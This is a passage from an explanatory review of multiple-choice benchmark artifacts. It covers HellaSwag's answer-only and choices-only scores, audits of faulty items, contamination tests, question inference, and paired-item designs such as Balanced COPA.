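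An empty prompt is unusual input for a language model, and Holtzman and colleagues had found probabilities with no preceding text unreliable. Chizhov and colleagues therefore also replaced the prompt with "Lorem ipsum dolor", meaningless Latin used as filler text. The results were similar, with more than 65% of predictions unchanged, so they were evidently not just an effect of the empty prompt.

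They conclude that the question text plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That is reasonable if "no decisive role" means that the text did not change the model's choice. The model may still have used the text, which can raise the probability of an ending that already ranked first.

The models also succeeded on the same questions:

| Solved without the prompt by at least | Share of questions |
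|---|---|
| 1 of the 10 models | 75% |
| 5 of the 10 models | 50% |
| 8 of the 10 models | 34% |
| all 10 models | 18% |

All ten models picked the gold answer on almost a fifth of the questions, and none did on a quarter. If their errors had been independent, all ten would have been right on about 0.04% of the questions, and at least one would have been right on nearly all of them. The leak therefore depends heavily on the item, which is consistent with the filter and the human checks working better on some contexts than on others.

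Removing the prompt lowered accuracy more on the ActivityNet questions than on the WikiHow ones. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that WikiHow's longer endings let a model work out the situation from the endings alone. Another possible reason, based on the Grover results, is that the difference in probability between human and sampled text grows with length. Both explanations may be true, and this comparison does not separate them.

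### Showing all the options at once

An evaluator can also test strong chat models with a *choices-only prompt*, which leaves out the context, shows all the options together, and asks for the letter or number of the right one.

A choices-only prompt can give very different results from answer-only likelihood scoring. In Chizhov and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B got 70% of HellaSwag's questions right with the prompt and 62% under likelihood scoring, while OLMo 2 32B got 50% and 65%. OLMo's likelihood score shows that the endings contained clues it could pick up, so its lower score with the prompt may reflect a weaker ability to follow an instruction to answer a missing question.

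*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 tests using a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models saw only the options, chose one and guessed the question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models chose the gold answer but guessed the wrong question. By this rule, 31% of the sampled HellaSwag items and 23% of the Social IQa items had shortcuts.

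These percentages are not comparable with answer-only scores because they leave out items where the models inferred the question. They also include lucky guesses. A model choosing at random on HellaSwag would be right a quarter of the time, usually without inferring the question, and those items would count. The 31% is therefore only slightly more than guessing could produce, and Social IQa's 23% is less than the one in three expected from guessing among three options.

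A model's preference for one answer position can also distort its score. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models only the answer options from 11,990 questions in Ukraine's examination for judges. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.2% on a large subset, which looks like a slight leak. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than the other letters. Scoring the likelihood of each option separately avoids this problem because the options have no positions.

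To allow for such habits, Ovcharov showed each question's options to Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight random orders. The model's accuracy averaged 38.3%, and it chose the right answer all eight times on 1,419 questions. Random guessing would be expected to do that on about 0.2 questions. As on HellaSwag, the options alone revealed the answer very clearly in a minority of items, even though people had written all of them.

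Stronger models also guessed more answers correctly. After Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could usually guess, Haiku scored 20.4% on the rest. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right with the question hidden, while most other models scored little higher than their preferences for certain answer positions would explain. A low score without the question therefore depends on the model tested as well as on the benchmark.

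### Why WinoGrande's answers give so little away

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues compared HellaSwag with WinoGrande, PIQA and Global PIQA, a newer multilingual test modelled on PIQA. They ran Gemma 3 12B on all four and separated the questions with grammatical errors from those without.

On PIQA and Global PIQA, as on HellaSwag, accuracy was higher on items with errors in the distractors. A badly written option is improbable, so the model can reject it without using the goal. On the two PIQA tests, accuracy was also higher when the gold answer contained errors, which seems to contradict this explanation. The researchers note that the same items often had errors in both the distractors and the gold answer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

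WinoGrande had no errors in its options, because each is just a name or a noun that fills a gap in a sentence. In one item, Sarah has beaten Tanya so badly that nobody could recognise her, and the model must decide which of the two went to jail. With everything before the gap removed, the model compares "Tanya ended up going to jail" with "Sarah ended up going to jail". These sentences differ only in the name and are equally well written and sensible. Only the removed text shows that Sarah did the beating. Errors in WinoGrande's question text made the task harder, as one would expect if the model has to read it.

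Despite the format, some WinoGrande items can be answered without their first sentence. In one, a GPS and a map help someone navigate home, and the person gets lost when one of them "got turned off". A map can't be turned off, so a model can choose the GPS from the second sentence alone. Since WinoGrande's answer-only scores stay at chance, such items must be too rare to raise the scores much, or other items must mislead the model about as often.

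Ovcharov found the same protection in LEXam, a collection of law exam questions. Its four-choice items list numbered statements in the question and offer answers such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, models scored at chance. The Ukrainian judges' exam also covers law, but its options are complete legal statements, and a model can recognise one that sounds like real law. The options in WinoGrande and LEXam give almost no information by themselves, whereas a HellaSwag ending is up to two sentences of prose, which can easily contain a clue.

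## What item-by-item checks of HellaSwag found

Anyone who reads HellaSwag's endings can see some of the clues. In an item about baking cookies, one ending includes "a gift gift", and in another the baker removes the cookies "into the oven". Edwin Chen discusses this item in *HellaSwag or HellaBad?*, a post for Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling and evaluation. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, dates the post to 4 December 2022, but Chizhov and colleagues cite it as 2023.

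### The Surge AI audit

Surge AI drew 300 items at random from the validation set and asked its workers whether each item had either of two faults:

- Another option was as good as the gold answer, or better.
- A reader could rule out at least one distractor without seeing the context.

The workers found at least one of these faults in 107 items, or 36%. With a sample of this size, the figure for the whole validation set probably lies between 30% and 41%.

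One of Chen's examples has both faults. Its context describes men playing lacrosse in a large field, and the gold answer is "are running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score". One distractor, "are in a field running around playing lacrosse", means nearly the same and is better English. This makes the item harder, because a model that chooses it loses the point for a sensible answer. Another distractor, "are holding tshirts watching int lacrosse playing", is garbled, which makes the item easier because a model can reject it without the context.

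Surge AI published only the combined total, so it is unclear how many of the items in the 36% are too easy and how many are unfair. Some of Chen's objections are also debatable. In an item about a race, he defends a distractor in which the runners go up a hill backwards, arguing that this could happen in a fun race. But the task in HellaSwag is to pick the most likely ending, so a distractor that is merely possible is still wrong.

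The audit also can't account for all the clues that models use. If every one of the 36% gave its answer away completely and a model guessed on the rest, it would score about 52% without the context. Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 2 32B scored 62% and 65%, so they must have found clues in items that the workers passed. Workers can miss such clues because a reader has to find something bad enough to reject, while a small difference in probability is enough for likelihood scoring.

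### Labels for the whole validation set

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 validation items. They told it which option was the gold answer so that the labels would not depend on its ability to solve the items.

| Fault | All items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
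| Language errors in the gold answer | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Language errors in at least one distractor | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Implausible distractors | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| Incoherent context | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Illogical gold answer | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Several correct options | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Another option better than the gold answer | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Spelling and grammar alone are a weaker clue to the right answer than the gap between 24.1% of gold answers and 68.6% of distractor sets suggests, because each set contains three distractors. If every distractor had a 24.1% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, 56% of items would have at least one faulty distractor. Reaching 68.6% would take a 32% chance per distractor. Errors probably cluster in certain items, which would make the true rate per distractor higher than 32%, but still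 lower than 68.6%.

Implausible content is a much stronger clue. Gemini labeled only 3.2% of the gold answers illogical, a rate too low for the 85.1% figure to result merely from each item having three distractors. One WikiHow distractor says that changing a car seat can improve its color "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which would be bad advice in any context. However, Gemini was shown the contexts and which endings were supposed to be wrong, so it may have labeled some endings illogical that would look reasonable by themselves.

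HellaSwag's two sources have different problems. WikiHow items have more faulty distractors, probably because their endings are longer. ActivityNet items have more faulty contexts and more often have several correct options. Surge AI's workers also found the ActivityNet items worse.

According to Zellers and colleagues, the original GPT model wrote the distractors for the ActivityNet items, while the contexts and gold answers came from existing video captions. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the errors in these items to GPT, which is only partly right, because the errors in 46.1% of the contexts are mostly the caption writers' own. The gold answers contain mistakes for the same reason, so a model that simply chose the answer with the most correct English would sometimes reject the gold answer.

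### How far the judges agree

The first version of the paper used a different judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's labels are public in PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* (2025), which also contains a filtered subset of the items. The Claude percentages below are calculated from the number of items that met each filtering rule. Gemini labelled bad language and incoherence separately, so two of its figures are ranges.

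| Fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical or nonsensical context | 40% | 31–35% |
| Ungrammatical or nonsensical gold answer | 7% | 24–25% |
| Language errors in at least one distractor | 39% | 69% |
| Several correct options | 21% | 8% |
| Another option better than the gold answer | 4% | 1% |

Both judges found more language errors in the distractors than in the gold answers, even after allowing for the number of distractors, but they disagreed widely about how common the errors were. Claude accepted a second answer as correct much more often than the other judge did.

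The instructions may explain part of this. Chizhov and colleagues showed Claude each item as four complete texts and asked whether any other text made as much sense as the gold one. They included a worked example about a triple jump video, in which the gold text ends with the jumper smacking the ground. In their sample answer, they treated a version that ends with closing captions as equally good, which may have encouraged Claude to accept other endings too readily.

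Human accuracy offers a rough check on these figures. If people pick at random between two equally good answers, they can score at most about 89% when 21% of the items have a second good answer, and 96% when 8% do. The crowd workers in the HellaSwag study scored 95.6%, which fits Gemini's figure much better. However, that score came from majority votes, and a majority may find the gold answer even when it is only slightly better than another option.

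Chizhov and colleagues also compared Gemini's labels on 100 items with two people's. On most faults, Gemini agreed well with at least one of them, and overall it agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the two people agreed poorly on some faults. Their agreement was only 0.40 on implausible distractors, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and close to zero on whether an item had other valid answers. The 85.1% and the 8.0% are therefore much less certain than percentages based on 10,042 items might appear, since labelling more items reduces sampling error but doesn't settle what counts as implausible.

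Balepur and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of writing faults in items from 12 benchmarks. It matched the human labels 79% of the time, but a judge that always answered "no fault" would have matched 74%. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47.

Their own audit used 19 rules from guidelines for writing exam questions, and every HellaSwag item broke at least two. An item can break these rules and still be usable. The rules include stating the question clearly and avoiding vague words such as "mostly", and a HellaSwag context often stops mid-sentence without asking a question. The estimates of 36%, 85% and 100% differ largely because the three groups counted different things.

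### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

Under likelihood scoring, a language error usually makes an option less probable. This makes the item easier if the error is in a distractor and harder if it is in the gold answer. An error in the context can also make the item harder, because the model has less reliable information about the situation.

A single misspelled word is more likely to change the answer in a short ending, because it lowers the mean log-probability per token by more. Suppose a model gives "field" a probability of 1/2 and the misspelling "ield" 1/10,000 (both numbers are invented). The misspelling then lowers the ending's total log-probability by 8.5. The mean per token falls by about 0.65 in a 13-token ending, the ActivityNet average, but by only 0.21 in a 41-token WikiHow ending.

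Some faults don't lower an option's probability. Once "vinyl" has appeared several times, a language model may assign a high probability to another occurrence, just as the repetitive beam-search text in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment had very low perplexity. A model might therefore give the vinyl ending a fairly high mean score, even though a person would reject it immediately.

Problems with the set of answers can also lower or raise a model's score. A model can lose the point for a reasonable choice if two options are equally good, or gain it by avoiding the worst options if none is good, without identifying what would happen next.

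Chizhov and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on items with different faults. The model scored 62% overall. The last column of the table is calculated from that score and the share of items with each fault, and its values could be off by several points because of rounding.

| Fault | Accuracy on items with the fault | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 59% | about 63% |
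| Language errors in the gold answer | 54% | about 65% |
| Language errors in at least one distractor | 65% | about 55% |
| Implausible distractors | 64% | about 51% |

The paper's appendix gives 52% instead of 54% for faulty gold answers, but this does not change the pattern. The other models showed similar trends.

Llama scored 65% on items with faulty distractors and about 10 points lower on the rest. Comparing the faulty items with the overall score of 62% understates this difference, because they make up more than two-thirds of the dataset and so largely determine the overall score.

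The opposing effects may partly cancel out in an average score, but they can still affect comparisons between models. Across 12 benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues found that models tended to score lower on items with several writing errors. Removing items with writing errors also changed model rankings more than removing random items did.

### Why the differences are not causal effects

Llama scores 10 points higher on items with faulty distractors than on items without them, but the two groups also differ in other ways, so the gap does not show that correcting the distractors would lower its score by 10 points.

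By Chizhov and colleagues' figures, WikiHow supplied about 74% of the items with language errors in the distractors but only 53% of the items without them. All the models they tested did better on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, so some of the 10-point difference could come from WikiHow's longer endings or its subject matter.

The source has the opposite effect for items with faulty gold answers. About 77% of them came from WikiHow, compared with 65% of the others, so they should have been slightly easier on average. Llama still did worse on them, so the accuracy difference within each source may be even larger than the table shows.

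At least 54% of all items have both language errors in a distractor and implausible distractors, since the percentages for the two faults add up to about 154%. Comparing items on one fault at a time therefore can't show which fault helped the model.

A causal test has to change part of an item's text while keeping the rest the same. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, ran an extreme version of this test on 1,000 HellaSwag items, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models saw all four options and answered with a letter. Replacing the distractors with names of unrelated cities raised accuracy from 73.3% to 98.5%.

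Since the contexts and gold answers were the same both times, the new distractors must have caused the increase. The result also shows that faulty contexts and gold answers do limited damage by themselves. Even a misspelled ending is easy to recognise when the alternatives are the names of three cities, so these faults matter mainly when a distractor is plausible.

But a city name is a far worse answer than almost any ending GPT wrote, so the 25-point increase does not measure the effect of a typo or an implausible phrase. To measure that, researchers would have to correct the errors in each item without changing its meaning and then score the same model on both versions.

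## What a high score without the question does and does not show

A model that finds HellaSwag's gold answers without seeing the contexts must be using some other information, but the score alone doesn't show which. The endings may differ in style, or some distractors may make no sense in any situation. The model may have memorised the items during training. When it sees all four endings together, it may also compare them or infer the missing context. Researchers disagree about which of these count as cheating, and further experiments are needed to separate these explanations.

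### Options scored alone and options shown together

Answer-only likelihood scoring runs the model on each ending separately, so the score of one ending can't depend on the other three. A choices-only prompt shows all the options at once, so the model can also use information from comparing them.

| Possible source of the right answer | Answer-only likelihood scoring | Choices-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
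| Differences in style | yes | yes |
| Distractors that make no sense in any context | yes | yes |
| Memorised items | yes | yes |
| Comparison among the options | no | yes |
| Inference of the missing question | only from clues within one ending | yes |

Gopher (57%) and OLMo 2 32B (65%) must therefore have got their answer-only scores on HellaSwag from something in the individual endings, not from comparing the options. A high score on a choices-only prompt is harder to interpret because it could come from any row of the table.

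In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) investigated which explanations hold. They gave four models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 2.7B) choices-only prompts from HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt began with worked examples in the same format, ten for HellaSwag, five for MMLU and usually 25 for ARC. An answer that was not one of the four letters counted as a random guess and earned a quarter of a point.

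In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest score was LLaMA-2 70B's 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline. Smaller versions of LLaMA-2 scored lower on all three tests. The ten worked examples may have given the models some information about what gold answers look like, but fine-tuning uses thousands of examples.

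### Style and implausible endings

Balepur and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, an older and smaller model than LLaMA-2, on the options without the questions to see how much it could learn from the datasets. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above LLaMA-2's 58.5%, but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. They concluded that a model can learn many patterns from HellaSwag's training items, while answering ARC from the options alone depends on knowledge from pretraining. ARC's training set is also much smaller, which may have made its patterns harder to learn.

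In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-4B, in the same way and got a higher score on HellaSwag, 87%. The method reached only 39% on MMLU, whose questions come largely from exams for people.

A fine-tuned model can use both the style and the meaning of an ending, so these scores don't show how much it relied on each. The best evidence for separating them comes from SWAG, where BERT scored 74.8% on the endings alone and 60.4% after Zellers and colleagues shuffled the words in each ending. Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, so word choice alone accounted for about 70% of BERT's advantage over guessing. Style and meaning are harder to separate on HellaSwag, because the distractors in most items include both language errors and implausible content.

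A model can reject an absurd ending or tell human from machine writing without seeing the context, but only rejecting absurd endings takes some knowledge of everyday life.

### Memorised items

If HellaSwag's items were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model might simply recognise the gold answers. Balepur and colleagues tested this with three prompts that a model could answer only from memory. All three included the question but nothing that would distinguish the options:

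- The gold answer appeared four times, as A, B, C and D.
- The four letters appeared with no text after them.
- The prompt listed no options at all.

In each case the model had to name the letter of the right answer. The four models scored close to the baseline and exceeded it only once, by a small margin.

However, these prompts detect only whether a model has memorised the letter of the gold ending. A model that had memorised the ending's text but not its position would fail all three and still pick it in a choices-only prompt. Balepur and colleagues describe their test as one of exact memorisation, and accept that it would miss a model trained on the items with the options in a different order.

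Another approach is to look for the items online. For the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues searched Google for each question with its gold answer and had GPT-5 judge whether the item appeared in the results. They found almost none of the 1,000 HellaSwag items they sampled, compared with 47% of the items from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. According to human labels, 86% of the flagged items were online, but the method missed many others. A developer's training data could also include HellaSwag's downloadable validation file, even if no web page displays the items.

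Chizhov and colleagues make two arguments against contamination as the main explanation of their HellaSwag results. One is that models repeat wrong answers with and without the prompt. This is convincing for weak models such as Pythia 1B, which kept the same wrong answer on 39% of the items and the same right answer on 32%. It is less convincing for OLMo 2 32B, where the figures were 9% and 64%. Repeated errors show that the model had not memorised those items, but they are weak evidence about how it got the others right.

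For the other argument, the researchers measured how similar each HellaSwag validation item was to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They reasoned that if a model had learned from the training set, it should behave differently on items with close neighbours there. Similarity did not differ significantly between the items on which Llama 3.2 1B kept its choice without the prompt and those on which it changed its choice. The result was the same for other models.

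This is evidence against one form of contamination, in which a model learns from similar training items. It doesn't show whether the model saw the validation items themselves. A model accidentally trained on the whole validation set could have memorised every item, including those with no close neighbour in the training set.

Chizhov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out contamination in models whose training data is secret, but point out that models trained on public data show the same behaviour. Pythia, for example, scored about 37% without the prompt, well above chance. Models trained on public data may also have seen the test, but other researchers can check.

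Gopher, whose developers had removed overlapping documents from its training data, also scored well when given only the endings. Memorisation may raise some models' scores, but a model evidently doesn't need it to score far above chance.

A subtler kind of contamination is possible, because HellaSwag's WikiHow answers are sentences from public articles. A model trained on those articles could assign the sentences high probability even on their own, without having seen any HellaSwag item. Gopher's filter may have removed such articles, but the three memory prompts, the web search and the comparison with training items would not detect this kind of contamination.

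### Comparison among the options

People taking multiple-choice exams sometimes guess by comparing the options. If three answers to a maths question are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out. Chandak and colleagues cite work by Turner and Kurzeja showing that picking the option that differs most from the others gives high accuracy on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.

To measure how much such comparisons help, Balepur and colleagues also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They turned these judgements into a score that they could compare with ordinary accuracy. If the model calls T of the four options true, it gets

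- 1/4 if T is 0, since the model would have to guess
- 0 if it calls some options true but not the gold answer
- 1/T if the gold answer is among those it calls true

A model that accepts the gold answer and one distractor therefore gets half a point.

Without the question, the models scored higher on ARC and MMLU when they saw all the options together than when they judged each one separately. Balepur and colleagues concluded that judging options individually doesn't fully explain the choices-only scores, and that models probably compare the options as well. They left out Falcon because it did too badly at true-or-false judgements.

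On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 again did better when given the options together, and it did better with all four endings and no context than with one ending and the context. Mixtral and Phi-2, however, did better when given the endings one at a time. The researchers suggest that these two models may have trouble with a prompt that contains four long endings.

Converting to true and false also loses information. Suppose a model assigns the gold answer a 90% probability of being true and one distractor 60% (invented figures). It will label both true and get half a point, although it gave the gold answer the higher probability. Some of the benefit of seeing the options together may therefore come from being able to rank them, rather than from detecting a pattern across them. Likelihood scoring preserves the ranking, which may help explain why it works so well on HellaSwag even though the model scores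 each option separately.

### Inferring the missing question

The options can also reveal the question. If they are oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a student might guess that the question asks for a renewable resource and choose trees. The student has then used some of the knowledge that the question tests, without having read it.

Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer its own question. As a control, the model also chose an answer after seeing an unrelated question from the same test. Accuracy was higher with the invented questions than with the unrelated ones in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were getting useful information from the questions they wrote. The method was about as accurate as the ordinary choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and more accurate for three of the four models on HellaSwag.

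The researchers then examined by hand some of the questions LLaMA-2 had invented for ARC. They sampled 50 cases in which the model chose the gold answer, and in 43 of these at least one option answered the invented question. Among those 43 invented questions, 42% had the same meaning as the original. None matched it word for word, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation. In a sample of 50 cases where the model chose a wrong answer, no invented question matched the original.

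The matches were sometimes loose. One original question was how logging companies' failure to replant trees might affect people who need boards. LLaMA-2 generated a question about what would happen if demand for lumber was high and the supply of trees was low. The researchers counted this as a match because both questions test the same knowledge.

Even with this generous definition, most successful guesses did not depend on recovering the question. It is also unclear how often a model infers the question without being told to. The two-step method and the ordinary choices-only prompt tended to succeed on the same items, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.32, but this may be because some items are easy by any method. Balepur and colleagues conclude that question inference explains part of the choices-only accuracy, and that artifacts could explain the rest. They did not check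 the inferred contexts for HellaSwag because its long, multi-sentence items were hard to interpret.

### What reasoning models write when they guess

Newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives researchers some evidence of how they guess. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-test pairs when the models were given the questions, but in only 15 when they were given just the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without the questions. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer hardly improved its guesses.

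The researchers sorted 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC options by strategy. The models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noted what the options had in common and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow clues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed a question before choosing an answer, its question matched the original 83% of the time if the answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Results on MMLU were similar, at 77% and 13%.

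The 83% figure covers only cases where the model wrote down a guess at the question, so it doesn't mean that 83% of all correct answers came from legitimate inference. Shallow clues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones on ARC, but no strategy reliably predicted success or failure on MMLU.

Some of the correct answers clearly depended on a flaw in the item. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

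A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked it in several ways. GPT-5 correctly identified which option a model had chosen from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered 42 items, for example by replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These results make the reasoning more credible, but a model could still pass the checks while inventing a plausible justification for a choice made on other grounds. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

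The *BenchMarker* audit shows that high choices-only accuracy can largely reflect models inferring the missing question rather than using shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a majority vote of three models chose the right answer without the question 83% of the time. After Balepur and colleagues excluded the cases where the models had inferred the question, only 6% of the items still counted as having shortcuts.

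The same audit gives another reason to be cautious about HellaSwag's 31% shortcut rate, which lucky guesses could largely explain. When ten models answered complete HellaSwag items, they averaged 74% on those with supposed shortcuts and 79% on the rest. If the shortcuts had made the items easy, the models should have scored higher on the first group. But the second group included items where the models had inferred the context from the endings, and these may have been easy for other reasons.

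Chandak and colleagues take a stricter view. They want to know whether a model can produce a correct answer, as it must when a user asks a question. By that standard, even an intelligent guess at the missing question is a shortcut, because users don't supply four options to choose from. Balepur and colleagues think such a guess can use the knowledge a test is supposed to measure, or an even more impressive skill.

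The disagreement is largely about what a test is for. ARC measures knowledge of science, so a model's ability to recognise from the answer choices that a question is about renewable resources, and then answer it correctly, is relevant. The defence is weaker for HellaSwag, because models score well even when they see each ending by itself. A model that sees several endings might infer that someone is bathing a dog and then choose the most sensible one, which would take some common sense, but much of models' success doesn't require this inference.

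### A model that can ignore the context may still use it

A high score without the context shows that a model could get many items right from the options alone, but not that it ignores the context when it has one. Similarly, a student who could pass an exam by spotting careless clues in the options might still read the questions and answer them properly.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on entailment data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and on a related dataset in which an extra sentence makes a claim more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI and 65% on the related dataset when given only part of each item, and 91% and 82% when given the full items. The researchers then rewrote the context of 600 items that contained likely clues so that the correct label changed, but kept the sentence with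 the clue the same.

In one item, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis contradicts it by saying that she is riding the ox in a desert. A new premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would still label the pair a contradiction and be wrong.

RoBERTa got between 75% and 90% of the edited items right for every type of change except neutral to entailment, where it got 42%. A simple word-counting model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24% on the others, so easy word clues could not explain RoBERTa's success. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score on partial input is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but can't prove that they are.

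Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object that this conclusion rests on a small set of hand-edited items. They found that models trained on complete items may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. The two results are compatible, because a model can use the context on some items and a clue in the hypothesis on others.

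The figures from Chizhov and colleagues allow a rough version of this test on HellaSwag. Without the prompt, OLMo 2 32B chose a wrong ending on about 34% of the items. With the prompt, it switched from a wrong ending to the gold answer on 23% of all items and to a different wrong ending on only 2%. Random switching would have led to another wrong ending twice as often as to the gold answer. Even the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B switched to the gold answer on 19% of the items and to another wrong ending on 7%. Both models clearly used the context on items they had gotten wrong from the endings alone.

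A high score without the context doesn't show how a model chose on the items it got right both with and without the context. The model may have used the context when it was given, even though it would have chosen the same ending without it. Editing HellaSwag's contexts to change the right answer would be a better test, but it would not work for items whose distractors make no sense after any context.

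### A low score does not prove a dataset clean

Conversely, a model's failure without the context does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with that label. Each hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, but one that also sees the premise can read the answer there without understanding anything.

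Looking at the premise alone would expose that trick, so they designed another in which each sentence contained a code word and the pair of code words determined the label. For example, code word B in the hypothesis meant entailment if the premise contained A, contradiction if it contained C, and neutral if it contained E. A model given only one of the sentences would score at chance, but a model given both could get every item right by learning nine combinations.

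Real data has weaker patterns of this kind. BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of each premise, its score rose to 74.6%, so with one extra word BERT solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require the full premise. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". Children near cameras in SNLI's photo captions tend to be smiling, so BERT could learn that "camera" with "crying" usually means contradiction, even though the noun doesn't tell a person whether the boy is crying.

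Feng and colleagues cite SWAG as a case where low partial-input scores were falsely reassuring, since BERT soon solved it. More generally, Chandak and colleagues point out that any one classifier's accuracy is only a lower limit on how well the options can be told apart.

SWAG may also have contained clues that involved the context, since BERT did almost as well when Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the context's words. For example, a model might prefer an ending that mentions a piano after a context that mentions a stage, without working out who is doing what. Removing the context can't reveal such clues, because they depend on it. Similarly, Gopher's chance-level score on WinoGrande's answers alone rules out clues that Gopher could use in the answers themselves, but not misleading associations between the answers and the surrounding text.

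## Ways to repair or replace the answer options

A clue in the options doesn't help a model choose the right answer if every option is right as often as it is wrong. Benchmark designers can guarantee this by writing items in pairs that share the same options but have different gold answers. They can also delete items that models answer too easily or give the existing contexts new distractors.

### Writing items in pairs

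The Winograd Schema Challenge used paired questions from the start. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big in the first question and too small in the second, and the model must choose what "it" refers to. The options are the same in both questions, but the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Any fixed rule that uses only the options, such as a preference for the word "trophy", makes the same choice both times. It therefore gets one question in each pair right and the other wrong, and scores exactly 50% on a set of such pairs.

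The guarantee does not cover the word that differs between the twins. *WinoGrande* gives a pair in which lions eat zebras because "they" are predators in one sentence and because "they" are meaty in the other. A model can match "predators" with lions and "meaty" with zebras without working out who ate whom.

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, used pairs to repair COPA, a cause-and-effect test with two options per item. They had found that RoBERTa scored 59.6% when fine-tuned on the options alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Even very common words were clues. For example, in 106 of the 500 training items, only one of the two options contained the word "a", and that option was correct 57.5% of the time.

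Five fluent English speakers then wrote a second version of each training item, with a new premise that made the wrong option right. In one original item, a woman hums to herself, and the options are that she was nervous or that she was in a good mood, which is the more likely cause. In the mirrored item she trembles, so the answer is that she was nervous. The original and mirrored items together form the 1,000-item Balanced COPA.

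Kavumba and colleagues trained models on each version and tested them on COPA's original 500 test items. They called a test item easy if RoBERTa answered it correctly from the options alone in all three training runs, which gave 190 easy items and 310 hard ones.

| Model | Training data | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Original COPA | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-Large | Balanced COPA | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
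| RoBERTa-Large | Original COPA | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Balanced COPA | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After training on the balanced data, both models did about equally well on easy and hard items. BERT lost nine points on the easy items and improved somewhat on the hard ones, which suggests that it had relied on the clues but could partly do without them. Balanced COPA is twice as large as the original training set. When trained on only half of it, BERT still scored four points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

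The mirrored items were slightly harder for people. On samples of 100 items, a majority vote of three crowd workers got every original item right and 97% of the balanced ones. In one item, somebody receives "someone's package" in the mail and takes it to the post office. A reader who misses the word "someone's" will choose the wrong option, that the package made the person curious.

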